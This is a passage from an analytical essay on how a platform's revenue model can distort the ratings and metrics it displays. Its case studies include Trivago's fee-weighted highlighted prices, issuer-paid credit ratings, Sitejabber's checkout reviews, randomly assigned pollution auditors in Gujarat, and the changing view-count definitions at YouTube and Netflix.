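A host can be responsible for a habit like giving everyone five stars only if its design affects how people rate. Design did affect ratings in the labour-market experiment that Garg and Johari analysed. For 90 days in the summer of 2018, clients saw one of six versions of an extra question, which was optional and private. One version asked for an overall rating from 0 to 5, and another asked the same question but offered answers from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" The others asked clients to compare the freelancer with their expectations or with other people they had hired.

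Each verbal scale had two negative answers, one neutral answer and three positive ones, so a client could be kind without choosing the top answer. The numeric question was new as well, so novelty can't explain why clients chose the top phrase so much less often than the top number. The verbal ratings also didn't rise during the test, whereas average scores on the same market had risen by about 0.3 points in a similar period after it introduced an earlier numeric rating.

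Rating inflation is therefore partly a design choice, but the experiment may overstate how much a host could reduce it permanently. Clients answered the new question alongside an existing score out of 10, which already counted towards freelancers' public ratings. If the verbal answers began to decide who got work, freelancers would have a reason to press clients for the best one. Garg and Johari cite an estimate that an eBay seller's first negative feedback turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a fall of 8%. Buyers who know how much a bad rating hurts a seller may soften it.

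### When better information pays: eBay

Buyers who have a bad experience on eBay often leave the site for good without complaining, because giving negative feedback takes more effort than staying silent, and at least one seller has sued a buyer over negative feedback. Nosko and Tadelis devised a measure that counts a buyer's silence against the seller.

They tested the new measure on eBay by showing one group of buyers search results that favoured sellers who did well on it. Chicago Booth reports that these buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again than a control group whose results did not favour those sellers. A host can therefore gain future sales from returning users by steering them away from sellers who would disappoint them.

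However, the experiment changed only the default order, not the percentage on sellers' pages, so buyers benefited from the better measure without seeing it. The experiment doesn't show whether eBay would have gained by displaying that measure, since a page full of sellers at 66% or 82.5% might have put some buyers off. A host can use an informative metric to choose what people see while still showing them a flattering one.

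eBay also changed how it collected feedback. Until the late 2000s, sellers could punish a buyer who criticised them by leaving a bad rating in return. The economist Maryam Saeedi found that the quality of the marketplace as a whole improved after a change that stopped this retaliation. Together with the search experiment, this suggests that a host on commission can benefit from honest feedback, at least when its reputation depends on thousands of sellers whom buyers have never met.

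### How Trivago chose the price it highlighted

A host can also sell positions in its default order. Trivago gathers hotel prices from booking sites such as Expedia and Booking.com. It earns most of its revenue from the fee a site pays each time a user clicks through to it, whether or not the user books. The sites set these fees by bidding. For each hotel, Trivago's Australian website showed one offer in large green type with a "View Deal" button. Three others appeared in smaller grey type, and users could find the rest by clicking "More Deals".

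The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) calls the green price the Top Position Offer and sets out how the algorithm chose it:

1. It removed offers whose fee was below a minimum that Trivago set, so a cheap room could vanish from the page if the booking site had bid too little.
2. It multiplied each remaining fee by a "priority modifier", which Trivago said reflected the quality of the booking site's web page, and then by the chance that a user would click. The result was an estimate of what Trivago would earn by showing the offer.
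3. It combined that estimate with the room price and several other inputs, such as the hotel's usual price, into a single score. The offer with the highest score became the Top Position Offer.

The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), hired the analyst Victor Bajanov, and Trivago hired the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes. Both studied data from four capital cities on three dates in 2017 and 2018. They agreed that the offer the algorithm highlighted was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. The highlighted price was within 1% of the lowest in 63.1% of listings and within 10% in 88.7%. But when the highlighted offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest one 95.9% of the time.

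The experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered. Bajanov looked at which offers had won and calculated that the fee accounted for 53 to 59% of the explanation and the room price for 1% at most. Parkes changed the inputs to see how the algorithm's choice responded, and found that price mattered most (46 to 60%) and the fee second (34 to 45%). Both results can be right because the algorithm penalised high prices, so booking sites that wanted the green position offered similar prices, and the fee then decided between them. Parkes compared this to a neighbourhood where landlords all charge about the same rent because nobody would look at an overpriced flat, so sunlight seems to matter far more than rent. The judge did not need to choose between the two methods, since the fee was a very significant factor under either.

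### What the highlighting earned and cost

*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2022) records about 111 million clicks from Trivago's Australian website to booking sites between December 2016 and September 2019. Of these, 93% went to Top Position Offers, the ones Trivago highlighted. About 57 million clicks went to a highlighted offer that was not the cheapest for that hotel. During the first 13 months, users clicked a highlighted offer in about 20 million visits and clicked something in the longer list behind "More Deals" in 1.4 million. A behavioural economist told the court that people facing too many options tend to accept the first one that meets their needs.

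The court took its money figures from a statement that Trivago and the regulator, the ACCC, had agreed on. The ACCC gave different figures when it announced the penalty, and described them as Trivago's admissions.

| December 2016 to September 2019 | Federal Court of Australia | ACCC, citing Trivago's admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from clicks on highlighted offers that were not the cheapest | A$92 million | A$58 million |
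| Extra fees, compared with clicks on the cheapest offers | A$53 million to A$58 million | Not given |
| Extra paid by consumers for rooms | A$37 million, or about A$30 million after cancellations | A$38 million |

The A$58 million in the announcement equals the court's upper estimate of the extra fees, so the ACCC may have presented the extra fees as the total. The consumer loss is also an estimate, because Trivago could not see every booking. Where it had data, about 3% of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held for all 54 million clicks behind the court's estimate, roughly 1.6 million bookings cost an average of A$23 more than necessary, before cancellations.

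Dividing the fees by the same clicks gives about A$1.70 for each click on a more expensive highlighted offer, compared with A$0.60 to A$0.70 if the user had clicked the cheapest offer. The extra fees Trivago earned exceeded what consumers lost, the reverse of Decker's result for Airbnb. The booking sites were willing to pay those fees for the position. A host in that situation has a much stronger incentive to distort what it displays than one that earns $1 for every $16 its users lose.

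Trivago also stood to lose less from disappointed users than eBay did. A traveller who overpaid still got the room at the price on the page, and would learn of a cheaper offer only by checking. Trivago spent about three-quarters of its Australian revenue on advertising, which could attract new visitors to replace any who left.

Until November 2018, many Trivago listings also showed a higher price in red above the highlighted one, crossed out as if the user were getting a discount. The red price was the lowest offer from the most expensive booking site, and it could be for a better category of room, such as a luxury room when the highlighted price was for a standard one. Trivago then removed the line through the red price and added an explanation for users who moved the cursor over it, but the court found that the comparison still misled people.

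### Trivago's defence and the penalty

Trivago admitted that its advertisements, which promised the "ideal hotel for the best price", misled some consumers until April 2018, and that the crossed-out prices did so until November 2018. It denied that highlighting an offer implied it was the best one, so the court had to decide that point.

Parkes argued that a high fee might be a sign of a good offer. A booking site can afford to pay more per click if more of its visitors go on to book, perhaps because the offer includes breakfast or free cancellation. He checked 85 listings where the highlighted offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one on display. In 87% of them, the two offers differed in something other than price, and the statistically significant differences favoured the highlighted one.

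The judge did not accept the inference. Neither expert knew how booking sites decided their bids, Parkes had not put a value on the extras, and his comparison left out cheap offers that the minimum fee had already removed. A site also has a reason to bid more for a more expensive room, because it earns more on it.

On appeal, Trivago argued that users would understand the green price as its recommendation, and that it had told them on the page that payments played a part. The Federal Court of Australia rejected both arguments in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). From August 2017 the explanation appeared only when a user moved the cursor over an information button, and it listed the "level of compensation provided by the booking sites" last among several factors. The judges noted that the explanation left out who received the compensation and how it affected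 the choice. They found it hard to avoid the conclusion that Trivago had chosen unclear language to keep users from learning how much the fees mattered. Users therefore had little chance to allow for the effect of the fees on the price Trivago highlighted.

In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. Trivago had proposed at most A$15 million and the ACCC at least A$90 million. Trivago said its profit margin in Australia was only 3.25%, so the A$53 million in extra fees had brought it about A$1.7 million in profit. The judge considered the revenue a benefit as well, since most of it had paid for advertising that attracted more users. The penalty is about 26 times the profit Trivago calculated but less than the extra fees it collected, so how well it deters a company depends on whether the company cares more about profit or revenue.

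The judge found that Trivago had intentionally designed the algorithm and the website this way, and that its breaches of the law resulted from its business model. He made no finding about what senior managers had been thinking.

### The five cases against the four tests

The labour market belongs with the other four because its experiment tested the same kind of inflation, though it did not cover revenue.

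| Host | Two displays of the same data | Change in who pays | Same items on other hosts | Controlled experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fandango | Passes, unless the bug was an accident | No evidence | Partly: matched films, but different reviewers | None |
| Airbnb | Partly: rounding hid differences, but guests gave the high ratings | No evidence | Unclear: a small gap remained after matching | None |
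| Labour market | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Passes for design; says nothing about revenue |
| eBay | Passes: 99% for two sellers that score 82.5% and 66% on all sales | No evidence | No evidence | Points the other way: better information brought buyers back |
| Trivago | Passes: the fee usually separated the highlighted price from the lowest | No evidence | No evidence | None, though Parkes varied the algorithm's inputs |

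The case against Trivago is the strongest because the fee was an input to the formula that chose what to display, so investigators could see its effect without guessing at anyone's motives. The effect of a commission usually can't be traced this way. If commissions influenced Fandango's rounding or Airbnb's threshold for five stars, they did so through the people who made or tolerated those decisions, whose reasons do not appear in the code.

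The eBay result also limits how far the Trivago case applies to hosts paid by commission. eBay's percentage meets the first test because it hides differences visible in the company's own data, but the search experiment suggests that the company could have made more money by acting on them. A flattering display can persist even on a site that would earn more in the long term from a better one. Managers may not have measured the gain, or may worry about angering sellers. Today's commissions are also easier to count than the customers who don't return.

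## Hosts paid by the businesses they rate

None of the five hosts just compared is known to have changed who paid it, so nobody could compare its scores before and after. Two credit-rating agencies did change. They grade bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, by how likely the borrower is to repay. The grades run from AAA down through AA, A, BBB and BB to the lowest. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in 1970 Moody's began to charge the issuers, the companies that borrow the money. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

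### S&P before and after 1974

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy or a change in the kinds of companies that borrowed would have affected both agencies' ratings, so neither can explain why the gap closed.

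S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a typical bond issue of around $50 million. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

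However, an agency that works under contract for an issuer may also learn things the issuer would not tell an outsider. Suppose an agency that sees only published accounts rates ten companies BBB. The companies start paying for their ratings and share their internal accounts, and the agency finds that six deserve an A and four a BB. Its average rating rises by a fifth of a category, and its ratings become more informative to investors. If the agency instead learns nothing new and upgrades two of the ten to A to please them, the average rises by the same amount, but the ratings become less informative.

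Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, looked for evidence to separate these two cases. He compared agencies that had adopted issuer-pays with agencies that still charged investors, before and after the switches. The issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to the investor-paid agencies. When they were more optimistic about a company, its later profits tended to be higher. Where their ratings differed from the investor-paid ones, the gap between traders' buying and selling prices was also narrower, which usually means that traders were less uncertain about what a bond was worth. Bonsall concludes that the higher ratings Jiang and colleagues found were more informative.

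Both studies found that ratings rose, but neither explanation easily accounts for all the evidence. Better information doesn't obviously explain why S&P raised its ratings where it expected higher fees, unless the issuers who paid more also disclosed more. The ratings also got better at predicting defaults, which flattery doesn't explain. The link with low credit quality fits either explanation, because private information matters most for companies whose financial health is uncertain. Both effects may have occurred, since an agency could become more accurate overall while being too generous to its best-paying clients.

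### Ratings that investors pay for

Even a rater paid by its readers may have reason to give generous grades. Its readers want to avoid bad investments, but those who already own a bond may prefer a good grade to an accurate one. Many funds are also allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a generous rating lets them buy riskier bonds that pay more interest.

Egan-Jones, a US agency, earns most of its revenue from subscriptions by institutional investors. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) finds that when more of the agency's clients hold a company's bonds or shares, Egan-Jones gives that company more optimistic and less accurate ratings and is slower to downgrade it. Clients buying what Egan-Jones recommends could explain the optimism but not the lower accuracy.

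An experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) tested whether a client's interests affect ratings. Participants acting as raters gave a company a higher rating when an important client of their agency stood to gain from a rise in the company's price, and a lower one when the client had bet on a fall. The bias was smaller when the company's own investors were more sophisticated, and so better able to notice an inaccurate rating.

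Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies paid by issuers, and found that neither revenue model consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. The difference between S&P and Fitch, which both charge issuers, therefore mattered at least as much as who paid.

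The way ratings changed did differ between revenue models. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and was less likely to cut one by several steps at once, but it also reversed its rating changes more often. An investor who needs early warnings may accept some false alarms, while one who must sell whenever a rating falls would probably prefer fewer changes.

### Slow downgrades for paying clients

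A credit rating can be accurate when issued but become too high later if the agency does not lower it when the company weakens. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, looked for such delays in loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line on these terms in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed the rate, but a downgrade from A to A− would have raised it by 0.01 percentage points, costing Disney up to $225,000 a year.

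The cost of a downgrade therefore changes as a company moves up or down the scale. Herpfer and Maturana used these changes to compare each borrower with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between companies that choose these loans and companies that don't. They studied 1,988 loans made between 2000 and 2016 to 510 companies rated by S&P or Moody's.

In an average quarter, the agencies downgraded 2.6% of borrowers. The chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, when it would have cost the borrower an extra 0.12 percentage points of interest (one standard deviation). Downgrades also came about 155 days later for each such increase in cost. The agencies were more reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate, and when the client was likely to bring them more business.

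Herpfer and Maturana tested several other explanations:

- Companies facing costly downgrades might hide bad news from the agencies. But the pattern also held after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when everyone could see that the affected companies were in trouble.
- Managers who expected good results might have chosen contracts with steeper penalties. But companies with costlier downgrades did not do better afterwards, and the effect remained when the comparison was within a single loan, whose terms were already fixed.
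- Companies might have cut their debts to avoid the penalty. But their borrowing showed no relationship with the cost of a downgrade.

The pattern also did not appear in loans whose interest rate depended on accounting ratios and so would not change with a downgrade. Among companies with the same rating, those facing a costlier downgrade were closer to default by a standard measure. The issuer-paid ratings from the 1970s that Bonsall studied predicted defaults better than the alternatives, but the more recent ones were less accurate for the clients that stood to lose the most from a downgrade.

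S&P and Moody's later paid large settlements to the US government for inflating ratings of mortgage-related securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and both promised to keep commercial concerns out of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found that the effect was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, with no weakening after the settlements.

The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem, since they charged more interest when a downgrade would be costly. They were also more likely to sell those loans, and sold them sooner. The extra interest buyers demanded shrank significantly within a year of the loan's start. The buyers included mutual funds, which tend to know less about borrowers than banks do, so people who relied on the rating probably bore most of the cost of a slow downgrade.

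### Selling other ratings to the same client

A company's payment for one rating may also influence another rating it receives. Moody's and S&P bought Vigeo Eiris and RobecoSAM, which rate businesses on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Xuanbo Li, Yun Lou and Liandong Zhang studied whether companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings received better ESG ratings after these purchases. Mirova's *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* summarises their study.

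The study compared each ESG score with the average from three raters that Moody's and S&P did not own. Before the acquisitions, scores for clients and non-clients moved together. Afterwards, clients' scores rose by 0.134 relative to non-clients', about 17% of a standard deviation. The increase was 0.214 for the third of clients with the closest credit-rating relationships and 0.108 for the third with the loosest. It was smaller for companies that disclosed more about their own ESG record, which leaves a rater less room to be generous.

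As with S&P in 1974, the new owner might have raised its clients' scores because it knew more about them. But better-informed ratings would be expected to predict lower greenhouse gas emissions, and among clients, higher ESG ratings predicted higher emissions in later years. Emissions are only one part of an ESG rating, however. Li, Lou and Zhang acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of what happened inside the agencies and cannot rule out every other explanation. They also had no rating known to be unbiased to compare with, because the three outside raters may have biases of their own.

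### Sitejabber's ratings from the checkout page

Some review sites sell businesses the tools for collecting their reviews. Sitejabber, a US site with profile pages for over 130,000 businesses, offers a free basic service and charges for extras, which included an automatic survey. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described how the survey worked in its 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of GGL Projects, Inc*.

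After paying on the website of a Sitejabber client, customers saw a box on the confirmation page asking them to rate their "shopping experience so far" from one to five stars. They had not yet received anything, but Sitejabber published their answers as reviews of the business and counted them in the business's average rating like any others. Sitejabber's profile pages then stated that the rating showed most customers were "generally satisfied with their purchases". The FTC gave figures for three clients.

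| Client | Reviews displayed | Average displayed | Share from checkout | Average without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | 83,153 | 4.72 | Over 98% | 2.19, from 1,443 reviews |
| Window coverings shop | 101,956 | 4.81 | 99.2% | 3.98, from 836 reviews |
| Fashion shop | 27,966 | 4.4 | 81% | 3.3, from about 5,200 reviews |

For the furniture shop's average to reach 4.72, its checkout ratings must have averaged about 4.8. Sitejabber ranked the shop first among furniture sites.

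The 2.19 is also an unreliable measure of the furniture shop. More than 1,100 of the 1,443 remaining reviews were unsolicited, and someone with a broken sofa has more reason to seek out a review site than someone with a good one. The fashion shop gives a fairer comparison because most of its remaining reviews came from verified buyers who had been asked for their opinion. Its average still fell by more than a star.

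Sitejabber sold businesses surveys of their customers at checkout rather than higher scores directly. Its presentation to potential clients described this as "capturing your customers at their happiest". A customer service manager also told a client that the surveys helped the client's profile appear higher in search results, because profiles with more reviews usually did. Politeness and fake reviews, which complicate other cases of high ratings, are not needed to explain these, because the customers were real and may well have been honest about the checkout.

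To see what the score contained, a visitor had to hover over the review count. The breakdown that appeared labelled the checkout ratings "Solicited – Verified Website Experience". To learn what that meant, the visitor had to scroll down to one of those reviews and hover over its label.

Sitejabber moved these reviews to a separate tab for online retailers in early 2024, after the FTC had begun to investigate. The FTC's final order, approved in January 2025, prohibits Sitejabber from misrepresenting any rating or review it collects, moderates or displays, and from helping others to do so. A further violation could cost up to $51,744. The order itself required no payment because the conduct fell outside the US rule on fake reviews, according to *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews* in Advertising Law Updates.

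*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) argued that mixing checkout ratings with reviews from people who had used the products made the whole star rating deceptive. By that reasoning, a host cannot defend an average rating by pointing to the genuine reviews it includes.

### Does Yelp favour its advertisers?

Business owners have accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refuse to advertise. Yelp could do this because its software chooses which reviews count, and its advertising revenue gives it a motive.

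If Yelp's review software favoured advertisers, it would filter out more of their one-star reviews, and fewer of their five-star reviews, than it does for similar businesses that don't advertise. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied the restaurant reviews that Yelp had filtered out and found no evidence that it treated advertisers differently. Restaurants seemed to be faking reviews themselves, and did so more when their reputation was weak.

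This result covers only how the software filters reviews. Yelp could still favour advertisers elsewhere on the page, for example in the order of reviews. But the result is useful evidence because bias in the filter would change the displayed average the most.

Yelp and Sitejabber may differ because they sell different things. Sitejabber's clients bought a tool marketed on the promise of a better score. Yelp's clients buy the attention of returning users, and Yelp would lose those users if it sent them to bad restaurants.

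### Zillow's climate-risk scores

Zillow, the largest US property listings site, earns much of its money from estate agents, who pay it for introductions to buyers. It also depends on agents for its listings. These come from local databases called multiple listing services, which brokers and agents fund.

In 2024 Zillow began to show scores from First Street, a company that models climate risk, for five risks to each home: flood, wildfire, wind, heat and air quality. In November 2025, after complaints from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, one of the largest listing databases, Zillow removed the scores from more than one million listings. According to the New York Times report quoted in SEJ's *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* (2025), agents had complained that the scores hurt sales, and some homeowners had found no way to challenge them.

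The California service said it objected because the predictions were inaccurate. Its chief executive, Art Carter, told Inman, a property news site, that the flood model gave entire neighbourhoods that had not flooded in 40 or 50 years a 50% chance of flooding that year and a 99% chance within five years. He added that most of these predictions had been in place for almost five years.

If the 50% figure had been right all along, the chance of 40 dry years in a row would be less than one in a trillion. The risk may have risen recently, but it would have had to rise enormously. The five dry years since the predictions appeared are weaker evidence. A neighbourhood with a 99% risk of flooding within five years still has a one-in-a-hundred chance of staying dry. A critic who searched a large state for failed predictions would therefore find a few even if the model were sound. A fair test would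 take every home with a 50% prediction and count how many flooded.

Experts outside the dispute also doubt that models can score individual homes precisely. FlowingData's *Zillow removed climate risk scores because property level modeling is not foolproof* (2025) quotes Howard Botts, chief scientist of the property data company Cotality, as saying a modeller would need to know a building's foundation, whether it has a basement, and the height of its first floor. FlowingData considers the models' unreliability the main issue and political pressure a lesser one.

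Concerns about the flood model don't explain everything Zillow did. It also removed the heat, wind, wildfire and air scores, and it removed them nationwide, though the complaint came from California. Zillow said it was following "varying" requirements of listing services and wanted a consistent experience for its users. *Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?* (Real Estate News, 2025) reports that the California service had made no new rules about climate data. Dependence on listing services did not force every site to remove the scores. *Zillow removes climate risk scores after agents complain about sales* (Engadget) reports that Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com still displayed First Street's scores after Zillow stopped.

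Zillow could have kept the scores that nobody had shown to be wrong, displayed broad bands instead of exact probabilities, or let owners submit corrections. It removed the scores from its listings, which is the option agents would like best, but that doesn't prove it did so to please them. The listings still show official flood zones and a link to First Street's website, where buyers can look up a home's scores. But as with Trivago's "More Deals" button, far fewer people are likely to click the link than would have seen the scores on the page.

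### Assigning auditors at random in Gujarat

If payment from the rated party distorts ratings, a regulator can change who chooses and pays the rater. The best test of this remedy was in Gujarat, India, where a court had required heavily polluting factories to submit yearly reports from private auditors that the factories hired and paid.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued as before. For the rest, chosen at random, the experiment changed four things:

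1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time).
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

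Plants that hired their own auditors paid them an average of 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but when the researchers repeated the measurements near the end of the experiment, they found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

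| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings at plants that hired their own auditor falsely showed the plant within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditing firms worked for both groups of plants at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants it was assigned to than at plants that hired it, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

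The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The average fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if a few extreme readings are capped.

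Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors did report noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, although that comparison was not randomised. The parts also seem likely to work best together, because a plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if the fee is fixed, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checks could take the fee and invent the readings.

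Pollution is unusually easy to check because a second team can repeat a measurement ten days later, whereas a bond rater's mistakes may take years to show, and two diners can honestly disagree about the same restaurant. The law also required the plants to submit a report, though about 30% failed to do so in a given year. When sellers can decline a certificate, as in the certification models, they might not pay for a strict one.

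Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. By 2019 it had not introduced the repeat on-site measurements, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were feasible. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but did not change their systems, partly because they had no existing auditors to reform.

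In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They mention audits that a company assigns, but don't explain how these fit with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

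## Hosts paid for attention and participation

YouTube and Netflix both publish numbers that make videos look popular, though nobody pays them for good ratings. YouTube earns most of its money from advertising, while Netflix relies on subscriptions and, since late 2022, some advertising. Either company can raise its published numbers by changing what counts as a view, without gaining any viewers.

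### How the definition changes the count

Suppose four households start a 100-minute film. One watches for 1 minute, one for 5 minutes and one for 75 minutes, and the last watches the whole film twice.

| What counts | Who has used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every start or replay | YouTube, for its short videos since March 2025 | 5 |
| Households that watched at least 2 minutes | Netflix, from January 2020 | 3 |
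| Households that watched at least 70% | Netflix, before that | 2 |
| Total time watched | Netflix, from 2021 | 4.7 hours |
| Total time watched, divided by running time | Netflix, from June 2023 | 2.8 |

Each of these is an accurate count of something, but a reader who sees "5 views" beside one film and "2 views" beside another will assume that the first was more popular.

### YouTube's two view counts

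Shorts are YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes, which play one after another as the user swipes. Until 31 March 2025, YouTube counted a view of a Short only if the user watched for some time. Since then, it has counted every start and every replay. It kept the stricter count under the name "engaged views" and still uses it to decide which creators qualify for a share of advertising revenue and how much they earn.

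On 24 August 2026, YouTube (2026) began applying the new rule to every format. A long video now gains a view if it autoplays on the home page or if someone hovers over its thumbnail long enough to start it. An engaged view requires the viewer to click or to watch past the first few seconds. YouTube displays the view count publicly but bases its payments and most of its analytics on engaged views. The change did not affect its recommendations.

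YouTube told creators that their counts would rise faster but did not say by how much. Two outside companies with access to creators' accounts soon measured the difference. Agentio, which matches creators with advertisers, looked at more than 75,000 videos, which had about 549 million public views and 330 million engaged ones, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube's new public viewcounts over-report actual engagement by 40%*. That 40% is the share of public views that were not engaged. The public count was 66% higher than the engaged count. Podtrac (2026), which measures podcast audiences, studied 84.2 million views from two days in late August. Engaged views made up 64% of views for podcast episodes and 58% for other videos on the same channels, so the new rule inflates some kinds of video more than others.

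The change also makes growth hard to measure. In June 2025, YouTube's chief executive announced in *Neal Mohan at Cannes Lions 2025* (2025) that Shorts averaged over 200 billion views a day. According to dev.ua, the figure for March 2024 was 70 billion, but the definition changed in between. If six in ten of the 200 billion were engaged views, as in Agentio's later sample of different videos, the count under the old definition would have been about 120 billion. Daily views would then have grown by about 70%, whereas the published figures nearly tripled.

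YouTube said that creators wanted one definition of a view for all formats. In its announcement, quoted in *YouTube now counts video views immediately, 'from the very first frame'* (Schoon, 2026), it also hoped that creators could "confidently express their true scale and value to brand partners and sponsors". The earlier change to Shorts matched the way Instagram counts plays. Tubefilter (2025) attributed this change to YouTube's need to show advertisers that Shorts perform as well as rival apps' videos. A host with a strict count is at a disadvantage once its rivals have loosened theirs, because a creator who posts the same clip on two apps will see a smaller number on the stricter one.

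These reasons are compatible, but YouTube could have standardised on the stricter definition instead. It did so for creators' pay, where counting starts would send money to videos that people swipe past. PPC Land (2026) reported that in August 2026 YouTube also announced it would double the entry requirements for its revenue-sharing programme from February 2027, to 8,000 hours of qualifying viewing or 20 million qualifying Shorts views. A creator's public count is therefore rising as payment, which depends on the stricter count, becomes harder to reach.

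Sponsors who pay creators directly bear most of the risk. If a sponsor pays $20 per thousand public views and a video has 60,000 engaged views, the sponsor owes $1,200 under a strict count. If the public count shows 100,000, the sponsor owes $2,000 for the same audience, unless it knows to negotiate the rate down to $12. Creators can see both counts, but sponsors see only the higher one unless a creator shares the other. YouTube also did not announce any recalculation of older totals, so next to a new video, one from 2024 looks less popular than it was.

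### Netflix's changing definition of a view

Netflix has defined popularity in at least four ways. In January 2019 it announced that more than 80 million households had watched the horror film *Bird Box*, counting only households that had watched at least 70% of it (Kelleher, Fortune, 2019).

A year later Netflix (2020) told shareholders that it would count any household that "chose to watch" a title, which a footnote defined as watching for at least two minutes. Netflix reported that the new metric was about 35% higher on average, and that the nature series *Our Planet* went from 33 million households to 45 million. It also reported that 83 million households had chosen the action film *6 Underground* in its first four weeks. This was higher than the figure for *Bird Box*, which was counted under the old rule. If the average difference applied, the old rule would have given *6 Underground*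 about 61 million.

Netflix said it made the change because its titles varied too much in length. Under the 70% rule, a viewer had to watch about ten minutes of a 15-minute episode but more than an hour and a half of the 132-minute film *The Highwaymen*. This was a real flaw, but the new rule counted someone who gave up after the opening scene as a viewer of the film. Advertising can't explain the choice, because Netflix carried none in 2020. Higher numbers were still useful for impressing investors, the press and the film-makers it wanted to hire.

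In 2021 Netflix adopted a stricter measure, ranking titles by hours viewed. It announced the change in *To All the Metrics I've Loved Before*, which quoted criticisms of its earlier figures, including "Nonsense" and "Cherry Picked". It also hired the accounting firm EY to review the numbers. Hours favour long titles, so in June 2023 Netflix began dividing them by running time and calling the result views. The film *Extraction 2* runs for 2.07 hours and was watched for 88.38 million hours in its first week, so Netflix reported nearly 43 million views.

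The last change reversed the order of two of Netflix's biggest series. ShortList's *The top 10 most viewed Netflix films and TV shows, ever* gives 1.838 billion hours for the fourth season of *Stranger Things* and 1.718 billion for the first season of *Wednesday*. The *Stranger Things* season is nearly twice as long, so it had about 140 million views, compared with 252 million for *Wednesday*. Neither order is the correct one, because a viewer deciding what to try may care how many people watched a series through, while Netflix, which wants to keep subscribers occupied, may care more about hours.

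Under the 2023 definition, someone who stops watching *The Highwaymen* after two minutes adds about 0.015 of a view, whereas in 2020 the same person added a whole household to the count. Netflix's public metric therefore became stricter over the period when the company began selling advertising, which is evidence against the idea that advertising loosens every metric.

In November 2025 Netflix introduced a metric for advertisers called "monthly active viewers", which multiplies the number of members who watched at least one minute of advertisements in a month by the estimated number of people in a household. The result was more than 190 million. In May, the company had reported 94 million monthly users and 170 million viewers for its cheaper plan with advertisements, according to EMARKETER's *Netflix releases ad viewership metric as streaming landscape changes again*. Counting only accounts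 would understate the audience, because people do watch television together. But nearly half of the 170 million came from an estimate of how many people watched on each account, which advertisers cannot check.

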